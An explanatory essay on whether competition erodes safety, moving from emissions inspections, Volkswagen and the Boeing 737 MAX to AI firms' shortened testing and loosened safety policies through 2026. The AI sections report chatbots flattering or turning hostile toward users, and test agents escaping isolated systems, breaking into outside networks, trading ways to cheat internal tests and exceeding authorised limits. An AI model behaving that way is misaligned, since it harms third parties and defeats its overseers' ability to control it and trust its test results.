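Drivers in many places must have their car's emissions tested at a private garage of their choice. A garage that passes cars it should fail will attract customers, but the extra pollution harms other people. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million tests at 11,423 garages in New York State. Garages with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of cars, and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. Newly opened garages were the most likely to respond to competition with leniency, while garages whose customers were unlikely to leave responded less. Leniency also rose most for cars whose tests were easiest to manipulate, so it is unlikely that garages with more competitors simply tested cleaner cars.

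The effect was tiny. Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026) write in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* that Bennett and colleagues' results imply another competitor within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by less than 0.1 percentage points, from 93%. Barahona and colleagues think this is because New York already had so many garages that one more made little difference. They studied Chile, where the government decides how many firms may test cars in each area and about half the markets have only one firm.

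One study used more than 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old to compare how the same firms treated the same cars before and after a competitor arrived. A new competitor raised the chance that a car passed its combined emissions and safety inspection by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate for the emissions part alone rose by about 5 points from 90%, so firms rejected only about half as many polluting cars as before. Pass rates increased most where a monopoly became a duopoly, and additional firms raised them only slightly more. Firms became more lenient at least six months before their competitor opened, perhaps to get a reputation for easy passes.

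Two competing test stations are in much the same position as the firms in an assurance game. The government fixes the price and drivers have to take the test somewhere, so two lenient firms share the same customers as two honest ones would, but also risk losing their licences. In Barahona and colleagues' model, either both firms are honest or both cheat. Both would be better off honest, and they had years of repeated dealings in which to settle on honesty, but in practice leniency appeared as soon as there was a second firm. This casts doubt on the idea that two rivals who can watch each other will settle on the better equilibrium. Part of the reason could be that stations can't easily see each other cheat, since a rival's prices and queues may be easier to watch than the number of dirty cars it lets through.

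Pollution recorded by nearby air monitors rose by about 20% after a competitor arrived. That is a large increase for a change in roughly one emissions test in 20, so the estimate probably deserves some caution. Road accidents didn't increase, although the firms had become just as lenient about brakes and other safety faults. Barahona and colleagues suggest that drivers still find out about a mechanical fault when a lenient inspection station passes the car, and then repair it or drive more carefully. Drivers have more reason to act on bad brakes, which can injure them, than on a dirty exhaust, which mostly harms other people.

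Carmakers have responded to rivalry in a similar way. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study that used on-road measurements, because Volkswagen had fitted devices that recognised a laboratory test and changed how the car behaved. The researchers found more cheating where competition was fiercer, which they judged by each carmaker's market share and by how many similar models a buyer could choose instead.

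### When competition speeds up repairs

Software security gives a contrary result. *Competition and Patching of Security Vulnerabilities* (2010), by Ashish Arora, Chris Forman, Anand Nandkumar and Rahul Telang, measured how long companies took to patch flaws that were shared across several companies' products. Companies released patches sooner when more of their direct rivals had the same flaw. They also patched sooner when the flaw affected companies in other markets, so rivalry for customers can't be the only reason.

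One likely explanation is that the first patch reveals the flaw to everyone, including attackers. Customers of the slower companies are then in danger and can see that a competitor has already fixed it. Competition improves safety here because customers notice the delay and suffer from it.

The study concerns repairs to software already on sale, so it doesn't show that competition makes companies more careful before release. A company could rush out a product with many flaws and still patch them quickly. If competition also led AI firms to fix their models faster, that could limit the harm from faults that do their damage slowly, but not from a model that causes a disaster before anyone can fix it.

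### Boeing against Airbus

Boeing and Airbus together build almost all of the world's large passenger jets. In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its best-selling aircraft with new engines that would use about 15% less fuel. Boeing had been leaning towards an entirely new aircraft, which would have taken years longer. In July 2011 American Airlines, for years a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 jets from Airbus. It also ordered 200 from Boeing, but half of those were 737s with new engines, a version Boeing's board hadn't yet approved. The board approved it about six weeks later, and Boeing called it the 737 MAX.

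The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could automatically push the nose down when a sensor indicated the nose was too high. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors, and Boeing left it out of the pilots' manual.

An 18-month investigation by the US House of Representatives' transportation committee, published in September 2020, found that competition with the A320neo had put Boeing under great financial pressure, which led to efforts to cut costs and keep the MAX on schedule. Managers had a countdown clock on a conference room wall. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots of the older 737 needed simulator training for the MAX, which gave it a strong reason to play down anything new about the aircraft. In 2012, one of Boeing's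 own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS misfired in a simulator, and judged that the result would have been catastrophic.

A Lion Air MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157. In both cases a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft, and the American regulator kept it grounded for 20 months. By January 2020 Boeing put the cost at more than $18 billion. A year later it agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it in compensation to airlines, to settle a criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the American regulator.

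Airbus benefited from this. In 2018 Boeing delivered 806 aircraft and Airbus 800. In 2019 Boeing delivered 380 and Airbus 863. Airbus would probably have gained even more if it hadn't already sold most of what its factories could build for years ahead. The race therefore harmed Boeing, its customers and the people on board, but not Airbus. The hazard was confined to Boeing, because a fault in its software gave no one a reason to ground Airbus aircraft.

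This case doesn't fit well with the theory that firms take excessive risks because others bear the cost, since Boeing bore a very large part of it. Southwest's first order was for 150 aircraft, so the promised discount would have come to $150 million, less than a hundredth of what the crashes cost. Boeing had more than that to gain from avoiding simulator training, since other airlines wanted to avoid it too, but a company that understood the danger would hardly have taken the risk. It seems more likely that people under pressure to meet a deadline misjudged the danger, or that those who saw it weren't listened to. The models in which firms weigh a known hazard against a known prize leave this out, and it may be one of the more important ways a race does harm.

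It is hard to say how much the rivalry contributed. Indonesian investigators named nine factors in the Lion Air crash, including poor maintenance and the crew's handling of the emergency. The American regulator had also left much of the safety work to Boeing employees. Airbus was in the same rivalry, and no comparable fault in the A320neo came to light, although Airbus had moved first and had more time. This case may also be unrepresentative, because people remember it for ending in disaster and don't investigate duopolies that compete for decades without one.

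### What buyers can see

Competition seems to improve safety when buyers can judge it before they choose, and to reduce it when they can't. Companies whose products had the same security flaw patched it sooner because customers could compare them. Airlines that ordered the Boeing 737 MAX had no way to know how much the plane depended on one sensor, and Volkswagen buyers couldn't measure their cars' exhaust.

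Buyers also have to want quality, as well as be able to see it. Drivers in Chile could tell which test station was lenient and went there for that reason. Airlines wanted an aircraft that needed no simulator training. Poor safety also has to harm the buyers themselves, which would explain why lenient inspections led to more pollution but not more accidents. And buyers have to be willing to wait. Anyone can look up the quality of a protein structure in the archive, but scientists still cut corners because the credit goes to whoever is first. This pattern is more a plausible reading than a tested result, because it comes from only a handful of industries, which differ in many other ways.

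Buyers can judge only some of an AI model's faults. A business can try two coding agents on its own work for a week and keep the one that makes fewer mistakes, which fits Tsoy's argument that business customers will pay for reliability. The business can't easily check whether a model would help someone build a weapon or break into another company's systems, and most of the harm from that would fall on others. Rivalry could therefore make coding agents more dependable but also lead firms to spend less time testing for dangerous abilities.

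## Did rivalry shorten testing and weaken safety promises between 2023 and early 2026?

Between 2023 and early 2026, AI companies released several models after tests that some of their own staff thought too short. In the same years, OpenAI and Anthropic rewrote their safety promises so that the promises depended partly on what rivals did. It is harder to establish whether rivalry caused these changes. The best evidence is a firm's own statement that it acted because of a competitor. Staff testimony is weaker because staff may know only part of what happened. Timing alone is weaker still, because when firms release something every few weeks, their releases will often coincide by chance. A firm may also hurry because of a rival without testing any less.

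### Microsoft's Bing and Google's Bard

After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Google's managers declared a "code red", an internal emergency. Google had built similar chatbots but kept them from the public, partly because they made things up. On 6 February 2023 it announced one anyway, called Bard. The next day Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, presented a version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot built on a newer OpenAI model, and began admitting people from a waiting list.

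In Google's advertisement, Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken in 2004. Reuters reported the mistake on 8 February, and shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by almost 8% that day, a loss of about $100 billion. Microsoft's demonstration contained wrong figures from the accounts of the clothing retailer Gap, though hardly anyone noticed for a week. Then users who talked to Bing at length found that it could turn hostile. It told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. On 17 February Microsoft limited conversations to five questions each, explaining that long ones could confuse the model.

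More time might not have prevented this. Microsoft had already tested the chatbot in India, where a user complained on the company's support forum in November 2022 that it was rude. Microsoft either missed that warning or didn't act on it.

The evidence that rivalry set Microsoft's pace comes from the company itself. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said at the launch that a race was starting that day, and told an interviewer he wanted people to know that "we made them dance", meaning Google. The New York Times later obtained an internal email in which a Microsoft executive, Sam Schillace, called it an "absolutely fatal error" at that moment to worry about things that could be fixed later. He expected whoever started first to be the long-term winner. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching website at the University of Texas, reports that Microsoft described the pace of the release as "frantic". It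 also judges that Microsoft violated most of its six principles for responsible AI once competition intensified, but this is an ethicist's opinion, not the finding of an investigation.

The New York Times reported that two Google employees who reviewed AI products tried to stop the launch of Bard in March 2023 because they thought it made inaccurate and dangerous statements. Their manager edited their assessment, but she said she had corrected mistaken assumptions and added risks. Google opened Bard to the public later that month and called it an experiment. Google had held back much the same technology until a rival released some, which is at least as telling as this testimony from inside the company.

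Neither firm seems to have gained much from hurrying. Bing's share of searches worldwide was still below 4% a year later, and Alphabet's shares recovered within months. One wrong sentence about a telescope can hardly explain the $100 billion fall in Alphabet's value. Investors were probably worried that Google had fallen behind, which would have given Google as much reason to speed up as to check its work.

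### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that handles speech and images as well as text, on 13 May 2024. The release was the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, a procedure for checking whether a new model could help someone cause a catastrophe, such as by building a biological weapon. According to a Washington Post article republished by the Sun Journal, OpenAI's leaders had set a launch date in May, and testers squeezed the evaluations into one week despite complaints from employees. Staff were invited to the launch party before testing began, and one of them said, "We basically failed at the process."

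OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of its preparedness team told the Post that a week had been enough to complete the tests, though the timing was "squeezed", and that the company was rethinking its approach. The team had rehearsed for weeks and had evaluators in several cities ready to start as soon as the model arrived. It had also agreed with the company's leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

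OpenAI says in an account published in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that more than 100 outside testers had access to versions of GPT-4o for several months before release. This is consistent with the Post's report, because the outside testers worked on successive snapshots of an unfinished model, while OpenAI's internal team had a week for its catastrophic-risk tests. But the usual summary, "one week of safety testing", understates what OpenAI did.

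The Post named no rival as the reason for the date. But Google was due to present new versions of its Gemini models at its annual conference on 14 May, one day after OpenAI's launch. Florida claims in its lawsuit that OpenAI moved the launch forward to get in first, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. The Tech Justice Law Project, announcing a group of other lawsuits, likewise says that OpenAI compressed months of testing into a week to beat Gemini to market. Its later *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) also alleges that Altman personally overruled his safety team. These are all allegations by parties suing OpenAI. So there is good testimony, partly confirmed by the company, that OpenAI compressed its tests to meet a launch date. The only evidence that Google influenced that date is the timing and the plaintiffs'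 claims.

The missing weeks of testing also probably didn't cause the harm that people are suing over. Axios' *OpenAI faces seven more suits over safety, mental health* (2025) reported that seven of the suits, filed in California in November 2025, allege that ChatGPT contributed to suicides and psychological injuries. The plaintiffs blame GPT-4o for flattering users and drawing them into emotional dependence. The tests that OpenAI hurried through were for catastrophic abilities, such as helping with weapons or hacking. Even months of those tests might not have shown how the model would treat a lonely person over hundreds of conversations.

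### Days where GPT-4 had months

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers only days to evaluate new models. The newspaper's eight sources included people testing o3, a model that works through problems in steps before answering. According to TechBriefly (2025), testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and they found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months. A test lasting a few days would miss capabilities that take that long to find, unless testers have since become much faster.

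One tester called the change "reckless" in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. Money and staff for testing had shrunk as well as time, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary by the financial site Investing.com. The sources were anonymous, but METR, a research organisation that tests models for several developers, said publicly that it had relatively little time to test o3. Former staff also complained that OpenAI ran some tests on earlier versions of a model and then released a different one. OpenAI answered that those versions were practically identical to what it launched, and that automation had made testing faster without making it less thorough.

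OpenAI's answer has some merit. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), in a version published four days after the newspaper report, explains that advances in reasoning let the company improve its models more often and with less training than before. The company therefore relies on automated tests for every model and adds slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or trials by outside experts, when its internal Safety Advisory Group wants more evidence. A firm that releases a model every few months can't spend six months testing each one, and it may not need to if each is a modest step beyond the last. However, the firm chooses how often to release models, and rivalry is one of the likelier reasons to release them frequently.

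The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that, according to the sources, OpenAI wanted to release faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. One tester gave the Financial Times a slightly different reason, that more people wanted the technology and so OpenAI wanted to release it sooner. A monopolist with eager customers would feel that pressure too. These are insiders' accounts, and testers usually know how much time they were given better than they know why.

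### The update that flattered everyone

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and within days users posted examples of it praising terrible ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. The company admitted that the model had become "overly supportive but disingenuous".

OpenAI published an unusually detailed explanation the following week. In training, it scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to produce more of those that score well. For this update, it had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like answers that agree with them, and the new score weakened the one that had kept flattery in check. Automated tests and a trial with a small share of users both gave good results. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and launched the update because the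 other results were good. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would treat such behaviour as grounds for blocking future launches.

This episode is a useful case partly because nothing ties it to a particular rival. It shows how a firm can release a faulty product without racing anyone. Boeing's managers similarly seem to have misjudged a danger rather than knowingly accepted it for some gain. Competition may still have contributed by influencing what OpenAI trained the model to do. People who enjoy a chatbot are less likely to try another one, so a firm with strong competitors has more reason to train on what users like. If so, a longer test would have addressed the fault but not the incentive that led to it.

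The damage was also easier to undo than most, because OpenAI could restore the old version within days. But that can't have reversed the effects of any advice people had already acted on.

### OpenAI's "code red"

In November 2025 Google released Gemini 3, which beat OpenAI's models on several widely watched tests. On 1 December Altman told his staff that OpenAI was in a "code red", the phrase Google's managers had used about ChatGPT three years earlier. He moved people from planned products to improving ChatGPT, as Qi recounts. The plans OpenAI postponed included advertising and AI agents for shopping and health. On 11 December it released GPT-5.2, a month after its previous model.

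Of the releases in these years, GPT-5.2 has the clearest evidence that a rival changed a firm's priorities, because OpenAI's chief executive announced the change to his employees. The evidence that safety suffered is much weaker. OpenAI took the extra effort from other products, and its head of applications, Fidji Simo, said that GPT-5.2 had been in development for many months and that the code red wasn't the reason for releasing it that week. A firm can respond to a competitor by dropping less important work, which gives its customers a better product sooner.

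The Wall Street Journal reported that Altman's memo called for "better use of user signals" to make ChatGPT more popular. User feedback had produced the flattering update in April. By December, OpenAI presumably knew more about the danger, but it was also under more pressure to please people.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

A firm can loosen a promise about future models long before it cuts any test. OpenAI's April 2025 framework sets two levels of dangerous ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" level, which could create a new kind of threat, also needs them during development, and OpenAI promises to halt development until it has specified those safeguards. The framework covers severe harms, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions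 of dollars in damage.

A section headed "Marginal risk" covers the case in which another developer releases a model at either level without comparable safeguards. OpenAI writes in its blog post *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that in this case "we may adjust our requirements". The framework sets conditions for doing so. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change. To avoid "a race to the bottom on safety", it must stay more protective than the rival and share information to back that up.

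These conditions are stricter than the five words suggest. The framework also measures some risks against a fixed past baseline. For biological and chemical weapons, a model counts as High if it gives a novice meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021, however many dangerous models other firms have released since. So a rival's release can lower the protection that OpenAI requires, but it can't change whether the model counts as High.

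A less conspicuous passage has fewer conditions and doesn't require an announcement. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning the danger that other firms' models already pose. If the group concluded that a rival's model had already created the danger, it could in principle accept weaker safeguards without using the widely criticised clause.

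The clause quickly drew criticism, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI (Fortune, 2025). The evidence that rivalry is the cause is as strong as it can be here, since the clause names other developers as the reason for any change. But the clause only permits weaker safeguards, and no announcement under it is known from the months up to early 2026.

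### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by the research organisation GovAI. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced that policy with a looser one.

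Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says of the industry-wide measures, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." The company's own plan includes keeping at least its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, whatever others do. But whether the company delays now depends on rivals, and its promises to delay cover only a "highly capable" model, such as one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year.

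If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon, it promises to delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise holds "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic can't yet. If a single competitor finds a better protection that would cost Anthropic no more to adopt, Anthropic says it will make a significant effort to catch up but won't necessarily delay.

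That leaves out the situation most like a race. If Anthropic is level with a rival, and the rival is careless or Anthropic can't tell how careful it is, no promise to delay applies. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Anthropic also decides for itself whether it has a "significant lead", and it would lose money by concluding that it had one.

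Anthropic's statements about its reasons are the strongest evidence in any of these cases that rivalry caused the change. The policy itself cites a collective action problem, in which the total risk depends on several developers and no single one can bring it down. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. According to The Edge Singapore's summary, Anthropic said it had to change the policy to remain competitive, and it also pointed to a shift in government policy.

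A firm may blame its rivals for a dropped promise because that sounds better than admitting that the promise was about to become expensive, though both could be true. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that, under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to stop if a model crossed the next threshold, unless it could be certain that the model was safe. Anthropic now says that one company may not be able to guarantee some of the necessary protections, such as security against well-resourced attackers. It might therefore have wanted to drop the promise even with no competitor close behind.

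How much Anthropic dropped is also in dispute. Participants in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong forum discussion, disagree about whether this kind of policy ever meant stopping alone. Some point out that earlier writing on such commitments discussed escape clauses and expected them to work mainly by leading to regulation. Others reply that a firm that says it will delay "if needed" can hardly mean that it will delay only if everybody else does. The recent versions give the first view some support. From October 2024, six months before OpenAI adopted a similar clause, a footnote in Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer had crossed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, provided Anthropic acknowledged the risk and pressed the government to act. The 2026 rewrite turned an exception into the main rule, and Anthropic kept the appendix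 on competitors in later versions.

### How one firm's relaxation reaches the next

A careless release by one firm can loosen other firms' obligations without any of them breaking a promise. Suppose a firm's safeguards could be scored by the share of dangerous requests they stop. OpenAI and Anthropic both stop 95%, and a third firm releases an equally capable model that stops only 70%. OpenAI's clause would then let it drop to 75%, because it would still be more protective than the third firm. Anthropic's promise to delay until it matches its competitors applies only while all of them can show that the risk is contained, so the third firm's release would suspend that promise too. Anthropic would keep the protections in its own plan, but it would no longer have to wait for better ones.

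A downward spiral between the two leaders is harder to produce. If both had OpenAI's clause and could measure each other accurately, each would have to stay above its rival, so any fall would stop just above the most careless firm. But suppose each firm underrates the other's safeguards by ten points. OpenAI sees Anthropic's 95% as 85%, decides this isn't comparable, and drops to 86%. Anthropic sees that as 76% and drops to 77%, which OpenAI sees as 67%. Safeguards fall nine points at every step, while each firm sincerely believes it is the safer one. The clause therefore depends on the promise to confirm a rival's conduct "rigorously", which is hard to keep when much of a rival's protection is confidential.

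Promises that depend on what rivals do can also spread improvements from one firm to another. A firm that says "I will wait if you can show that you are being careful" offers the kind of bargain that sustains pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, and gives the other firm a reason to be visibly careful. Anthropic says it hopes for this effect. But its policy's promises to delay mostly don't apply when it lacks clear evidence about its rivals, so the default under uncertainty is to go ahead. A policy with the opposite default, under which Anthropic waited unless it had evidence that a rival was being reckless, would be just as conditional and much more cautious.

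### Would stopping alone make anyone safer?

In its defence, Anthropic argues that if a careful firm paused, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful firm would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy.

For deliberate misuse, this is a strong argument. Someone who wants help with a weapon will look for the model that gives it most readily. If one firm's model stops 70% of such requests, it matters little whether another firm's stops 75% or 95%, because the attacker will use the first one. (It would start to matter if the careless firm later repaired its model, since the firm that had relaxed its safeguards in response might then be the weakest.)

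The argument is much weaker for accidents in which a firm loses control of its own system. Suppose a careless rival has a 10% chance of causing such a disaster and a careful firm has an independent 2% chance. The chance of at least one disaster is then 11.8%. If the careful firm relaxes and its chance rises to 5%, the total rises to 14.5%. The rival's carelessness hardly reduces the value of being careful. OpenAI's condition that the overall risk must not meaningfully increase should therefore rule out an adjustment here.

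If the careful firm stopped altogether, the total chance would fall to the rival's 10%, unless the rival responded by taking more risks. Stopping would do harm only if it pushed the rival's own chance above 11.8%. That could happen, for instance, if the rival took over the careful firm's customers and spent the money on going faster, or if the careful firm's safety research had been protecting both firms. But the rival's chance might also fall, since a firm with no close competitor has less reason to hurry. Anthropic's defence depends on which of these effects is larger, and Anthropic asserts the answer in its policy without giving evidence. It also says there that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before any rival had tested it.

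Tegmark told Axios in *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* that AI firms spent years holding off broad regulation, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. "It's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place," he said. A firm may be right that it can't slow down alone today and still share the blame for the lack of a rule that would slow everyone. Anthropic's policy does call for outside bodies to judge every frontier developer's safety arguments. If Anthropic justifies a risky model by pointing to its rivals, it must report what it has done to encourage regulation, and its board and an outside trust that elects some of its directors must approve the justification. Critics complain that the binding promise is gone and there is still no rule that applies to every firm.

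Something close to a test of unilateral restraint came within days of Anthropic's policy change, though on a different issue, when the company refused to let the American military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought its agreement left broad room for military use. The customer went to a competitor, as one would expect from Anthropic's argument about pausing. But Anthropic's app also rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the following days, so the refusal won it some customers too.

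## What did OpenAI and Anthropic do as their race intensified in 2026?

A few months after Anthropic gave up its promise to pause even if other firms did not, it and OpenAI began to hold back parts of their work, while still releasing new models every few weeks. Most of this restraint followed their own accidents, and only a little was clearly a response to the other firm.

### The June filings

On 1 June, Anthropic confidentially filed for a stock-market listing. Three days later it published an essay on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. The essay argued that the world needed a way to slow or pause AI development. Less than a week later, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that they too were working towards an automated AI researcher, and that a global body should eventually be able to slow development. OpenAI announced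 its own filing the same day, Hindustan Times reported.

OpenAI can hardly have begun its filing in imitation of Anthropic's, because a listing takes months to prepare. At most, Anthropic's filing influenced when OpenAI announced its own. Daily Sabah pointed out that OpenAI had already called for a similar global body in 2023. Anthropic offered to suspend development only if no competitor used the pause to get ahead, a condition that nobody expected to be met soon.

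At the time, each firm was releasing a new model every four to six weeks, so release dates are weak evidence of who was reacting to whom. If both firms released a model every five weeks and ignored each other, one in five of OpenAI's releases would still fall within three days of one of Anthropic's.

Both had a lot of money at stake. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, and slightly more than that in the third quarter alone. Investors were still disappointed, because quarterly growth had dropped from 145% to 45%. Anthropic's valuation fell from $2 trillion in mid-August to about $1.5 trillion in late October, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

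Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models had become less attractive relative to its rivals', partly because customers disliked several versions of Claude and partly because OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. Astra came out on 3 September, so it can't explain much of what happened in a quarter that ended four weeks later. Falling prices and cheap open models may also have worried investors. But if even part of that half-trillion-dollar fall came from a few months of weaker models, Anthropic had a strong financial reason to hurry.

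### Break-ins during testing

Over the summer, both firms learned that AI agents they were testing had entered other organisations' computer systems. In the larger case, OpenAI was testing more than 1,200 agents on systems that should have had no internet connection. Agents got out, and hundreds took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They also set up a message board where they exchanged ways to cheat on OpenAI's internal tests. Investigators inside and outside the company agree that it lost control of several groups of agents for weeks.

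Anthropic's researchers at first took this as proof that their own approach was safer, Hindustan Times reported. In late July, Anthropic disclosed that its test agents had also attacked outside companies. In its prospectus, it described four models that had reached real systems in sessions of 10 to 34 hours, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Anthropic ran the test with an outside partner and blamed a mistake that left the test environment online despite instructions to disable web access. It found no evidence that the models had tried to evade human oversight or coordinate with each other.

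These are technical explanations. OpenAI's barriers failed, Anthropic's were never properly in place, and neither firm noticed in time. In their published findings, neither firm names competitive pressure as a cause, and neither does METR, which studied the OpenAI agents' records with the company's permission. Critics and departing staff did blame competition. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic were "moving fast and breaking things" to win market share. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, called both companies irresponsible and said they were racing towards AI that improves itself, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

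The investigators' silence about haste is weak evidence. A company has legal and commercial reasons not to blame its own accident on haste, and the agents' records can show what the agents did but not why nobody had checked the network. Haste makes this kind of mistake more likely, but unhurried organisations make it too. A record that either firm had skipped a check to save time would be much better evidence.

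Anthropic warned investors that if AI builds its own successors, new models could arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

### A mathematics problem and a rumour

The clearest case of one firm reacting to the other came in September, when OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous open questions in mathematics. Its researchers had tried the problem after seeing online rumours that Anthropic had already solved it. People inside the company saw the result as a victory in the commercial race, according to Hindustan Times.

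OpenAI responded to a rumour of progress it couldn't observe, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model a firm responds to a rival's hidden progress only after the deployment lag ends. If firms respond to rumours, racing in secret gives a firm less of a head start and so becomes less attractive. But a false rumour could start a race between two firms that were both holding back.

This single anecdote doesn't show that competition made anyone less safe, because a firm can try a mathematics problem on a model it already has without shortening any tests.

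OpenAI put off its stock market listing until 2027 to see first how the market received Anthropic's, Yeni Şafak reported. The firm that lists first can raise money from investors before its rival does, but it also shows the rival what investors will pay.

### The pauses and the shelved model

OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face break-in. In August it said it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release. This kind of training improves a model by rewarding it for good results. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, and began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later. That Sunday, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend) and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

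OpenAI stopped again later in September, after an internal model got around security restrictions and reached the internet without permission (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). This time it paused both training and evaluation of its most capable models. It later said the pause had come at a "real competitive cost" (NDTV Profit, 2026, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*).

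Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported at the end of September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 only days before, so OpenAI was giving up a launch just as its rival had a new product to sell. This is good evidence that a firm in a race won't always release a model. But customers would have noticed and suffered from this fault, since an agent that exceeds its instructions might damage a client's files or break into someone else's network. OpenAI's decision is weaker evidence of what a firm would do with a model that mainly endangered people who weren't its customers.

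Anthropic suspended some of its cybersecurity evaluations after its own break-ins and paused the riskier settings in which it trained models by reinforcement learning. Amodei has also claimed credit for an earlier, longer delay, writing in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post very critical of the company). Only Anthropic knows how large its lead was, but if he is right, the unilateral restraint that set it back the most began in the same month that it dropped its promise to pause.

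On 12 September Amodei published the first of his two essays on pacing and committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access. Altman made the same pledge that day, openly matching Anthropic's restraint. This was a fairly easy kind of restraint, because evaluators take up staff time and learn some secrets but don't make the firm slow down.

Neither firm has fully kept this pledge, Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He thinks they are doing good things but giving evaluators less access than an employee has, because they have intellectual property to protect. METR's researchers examined Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and estimated that its models' ability to do well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as a year before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the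 evidence that METR had found most informative, Tech Trenches reports. A rival would learn little from this about whether Anthropic was holding back. If Anthropic slowed from 2 times last year's pace to 1.4 times, it would still be within METR's range.

### Anthropic delays a training run

Anthropic told investors on 26 October that it had recently decided to delay pretraining its next frontier model by more than a month. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from a very large amount of data. Anthropic also warned investors that such precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals, Yeni Şafak reported. On 9 November it released two new models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Ten days later it listed on the Nasdaq exchange and raised $81 billion, the most any company has raised in a first share sale, according to ABC News'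 *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

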